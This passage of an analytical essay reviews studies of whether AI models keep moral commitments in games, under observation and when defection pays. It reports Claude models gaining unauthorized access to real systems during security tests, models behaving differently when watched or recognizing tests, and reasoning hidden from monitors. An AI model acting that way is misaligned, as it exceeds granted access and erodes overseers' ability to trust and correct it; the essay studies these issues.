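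The most hopeful results come from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents devised training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But all ten problems already had public tests, so the agents may not succeed with failures that nobody can yet measure.

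Seven months after Kutasov's results, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, was more pessimistic. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that training of this kind "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Recent incidents fit this description. During security tests that summer, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to both the company's security practices and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had deliberately turned off some safeguards for the tests, but a constrained agent would have avoided unauthorized access without them.

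Training can also carry over to other games without making a model a constrained maximizer. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play games of up to 500 rounds with the same partners. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, the models cooperated less when they could see more of the past, because old defections kept provoking new ones. The researchers then trained one model on reasoning about long-term benefits in a single game. When it could see the longest record of past rounds, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in that game and three others. But the players knew that another round was almost certain, so the training had made the model a more farsighted maximizer without giving it a reason to cooperate in a last round.

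### Whom people would want as an adviser

Users could reward constraint by choosing AI advisers that follow rules over advisers that weigh outcomes. People seem to prefer other people who follow rules, as Everett, Pizarro and Crockett found in experiments with moral dilemmas.

Participants in those experiments were judging humans, and their preference may not carry over fully to AI. If it comes from people's fear of being sacrificed themselves, it would be weaker for an AI that only gives advice than for one that manages its user's money. People may also expect a machine to calculate, in which case they would infer less about an AI from calculating advice than they would about a friend. It is reasonable to expect people to prefer rule-keeping in AI agents that act on their behalf, but the evidence about human partners doesn't establish that they prefer it in AI advisers.

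If users do have this preference, it could be easy to exploit, since an AI can recommend honesty in every dilemma without being honest itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching a model to give principled advice also improved its own conduct, which gives some reason for hope. But the improvement nearly vanished when they left out the final revision of the advice. Users would therefore need to tell well-reasoned advice from advice that merely sounds principled, and they have less reason than a developer to look closely.

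### Anger without a price

Frank's agents keep their commitments because of what they feel. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for something similar in language models. In its one-shot game, a player divides 30 points with someone else while an observer watches. The observer has 10 points and can give up some of them to wipe out the divider's earnings. The number required varies by round, from 0 to 9. This resembles Jones's choice, since he loses more by prosecuting the thief than his briefcase is worth. The study compared about 1,000 people with 4,068 observers simulated by four models. Before and after deciding, observers rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were.

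The models reported more displeasure at unfair divisions than people did, and they punished more often. Displeasure was also more strongly correlated with punishment in three of the four models than in people. The correlation was −0.73 for OpenAI's o3-mini and −0.19 for people. People punished more as the division became more unfair and less as the price of punishing rose. The models tolerated an equal split but punished a split of 16 to 14 almost as readily as more unfair ones, and the price influenced them less.

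When the researchers stopped asking about feelings, punishment became less common. Asking had a larger effect on three of the models than on people. This suggests that the ratings influence the decision. But a model that has just written that it is upset probably still has those words in its context when it chooses. The experiment therefore shows that written anger affects what a model does, but not that the model would have an inner state like anger if nobody asked. The models also had no use for the points they gave up to punish, which may be why they were indifferent to how many it took.

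If such a reaction carried over to agents with real money, it would make threats very credible, but it would also be very wasteful. An observer that gives up 9 points to destroy 16, because someone received 14 instead of 15, wastes 25 of the 40 points in the game. Frank compared emotions to a tax, which people pay when enough is at stake. Two agents whose anger had no such limit could easily end up in a feud.

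Guilt, by contrast, benefits an agent only if others respond to signs of it. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups divided points over ten rounds. When a group had persecuted one of its own members, a signal of the group's norms repaired the relationship, but an apology from those responsible did not. An agent that felt guilty and apologized would have gained little in that setting. When a member of their group succeeded or fell into disgrace, the agents changed what they said, and even what they would pay to say, but not how they treated the rest of the group.

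### Keeping norms when breaking them is more profitable

An agent could also keep rules without anything like a feeling. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested this with MoralSim, a set of repeated games in which the profitable choice is morally wrong. In one version, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In others, companies can misuse private data or make a product that harms the environment. The opponent was a script that either always cooperated or always defected, so a model's choices could not change how it was treated.

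All nine models cooperated more when the game had a moral context, but the amount varied from 8% for Qwen3-235B to 76% for GPT-4o mini. Backmann and colleagues concluded that no model behaved morally throughout.

Unlike Backmann and colleagues' measure of morality, Gauthier's theory doesn't require anyone to cooperate with a defector. A constrained maximizer who recognized each opponent would cooperate only about half the time. They also recorded how often a model matched its opponent's previous move. If we assume the two opponents were equally common and ignore the first round, we can combine the two averages to estimate how the models treated each opponent.

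| | Overall cooperation | Estimate with a cooperator | Estimate with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o mini** | 76% | 79% | 74% |
| **GPT-4o** | 68% | 76% | 60% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 56% | 82% | 30% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 15% | 26% | 5% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 8% | 14% | 2% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to constrained maximization, while GPT-4o mini cooperated with almost anyone. Qwen came close to straightforward maximization. These results are averages over very different situations, so even Claude's pattern may not reflect one stable disposition. Claude may also have been playing ordinary tit for tat, since the games were repeated.

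Some games ended early if a model's payoff fell too low. GPT-4o mini avoided this in only 52% of the rounds where it was a risk, while Qwen always avoided it. If developers chose which models to keep based on these payoffs, Qwen would win easily. But the opponents couldn't choose their partners or respond to them, so a trustworthy model bore the disadvantages of constraint without gaining the trust that is supposed to make up for them.

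### Cooperation under observation

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, had groups of ten agents decide in each of ten rounds how much of their wealth to put into a common pool. The researchers tripled the pool and divided it equally, so an agent got back only 0.3 of each token it gave. Some groups included one or two altruists, which were programmed to always give everything. In some games, the agents saw what each of the others had given, and in the rest they saw only the group's average.

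When only the average contribution was visible and the group had no altruists, contributions fell by about 3 percentage points a round. Making individual contributions visible offset this decline, and so did adding one altruist. GPT-4.1 usually contributed less than it predicted others would, but it contributed more than its prediction when its contributions were visible and the group included two altruists.

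An agent that acts differently when others can see its choices may not be a faker, because other players can react to what they see over ten rounds. In a better test afterward, each agent played a single game with nine strangers who knew nothing of its past. Agents from groups with altruists were no more generous on average than the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash still gave generously, DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, and GPT-4.1 gave very little. Gemini's generosity looks like a stable tendency, since it had nothing to gain from strangers it would not meet again. GPT-4.1's earlier cooperation was mostly a response to its surroundings.

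The one exception was GPT-4.1 agents that had played in full view beside two altruists, which were more generous to the strangers too. Hu and colleagues interpret this as continued pretense, but an agent that is only pretending should stop when nobody is watching. The agents carried a summary of their beliefs into the last game, so they may have given more because they expected the strangers to be generous, as a constrained maximizer would.

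In all these experiments, the researchers were watching even when the other players weren't, and a capable model may notice this. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on the inner workings of models, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehavior in Anthropic's tests but had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. A perfect score from such a model is evidence of how it behaves when observed, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave otherwise.

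Developers can try to infer the intentions behind a model's conduct by reading its written reasoning. Lindsey warns that this may become less informative, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly. That could give developers something like Frank's blush, an involuntary sign of the model's intentions. Like the blush, it would stay informative only while it was hard to fake, so developers would have to avoid rewarding models for suppressing it.
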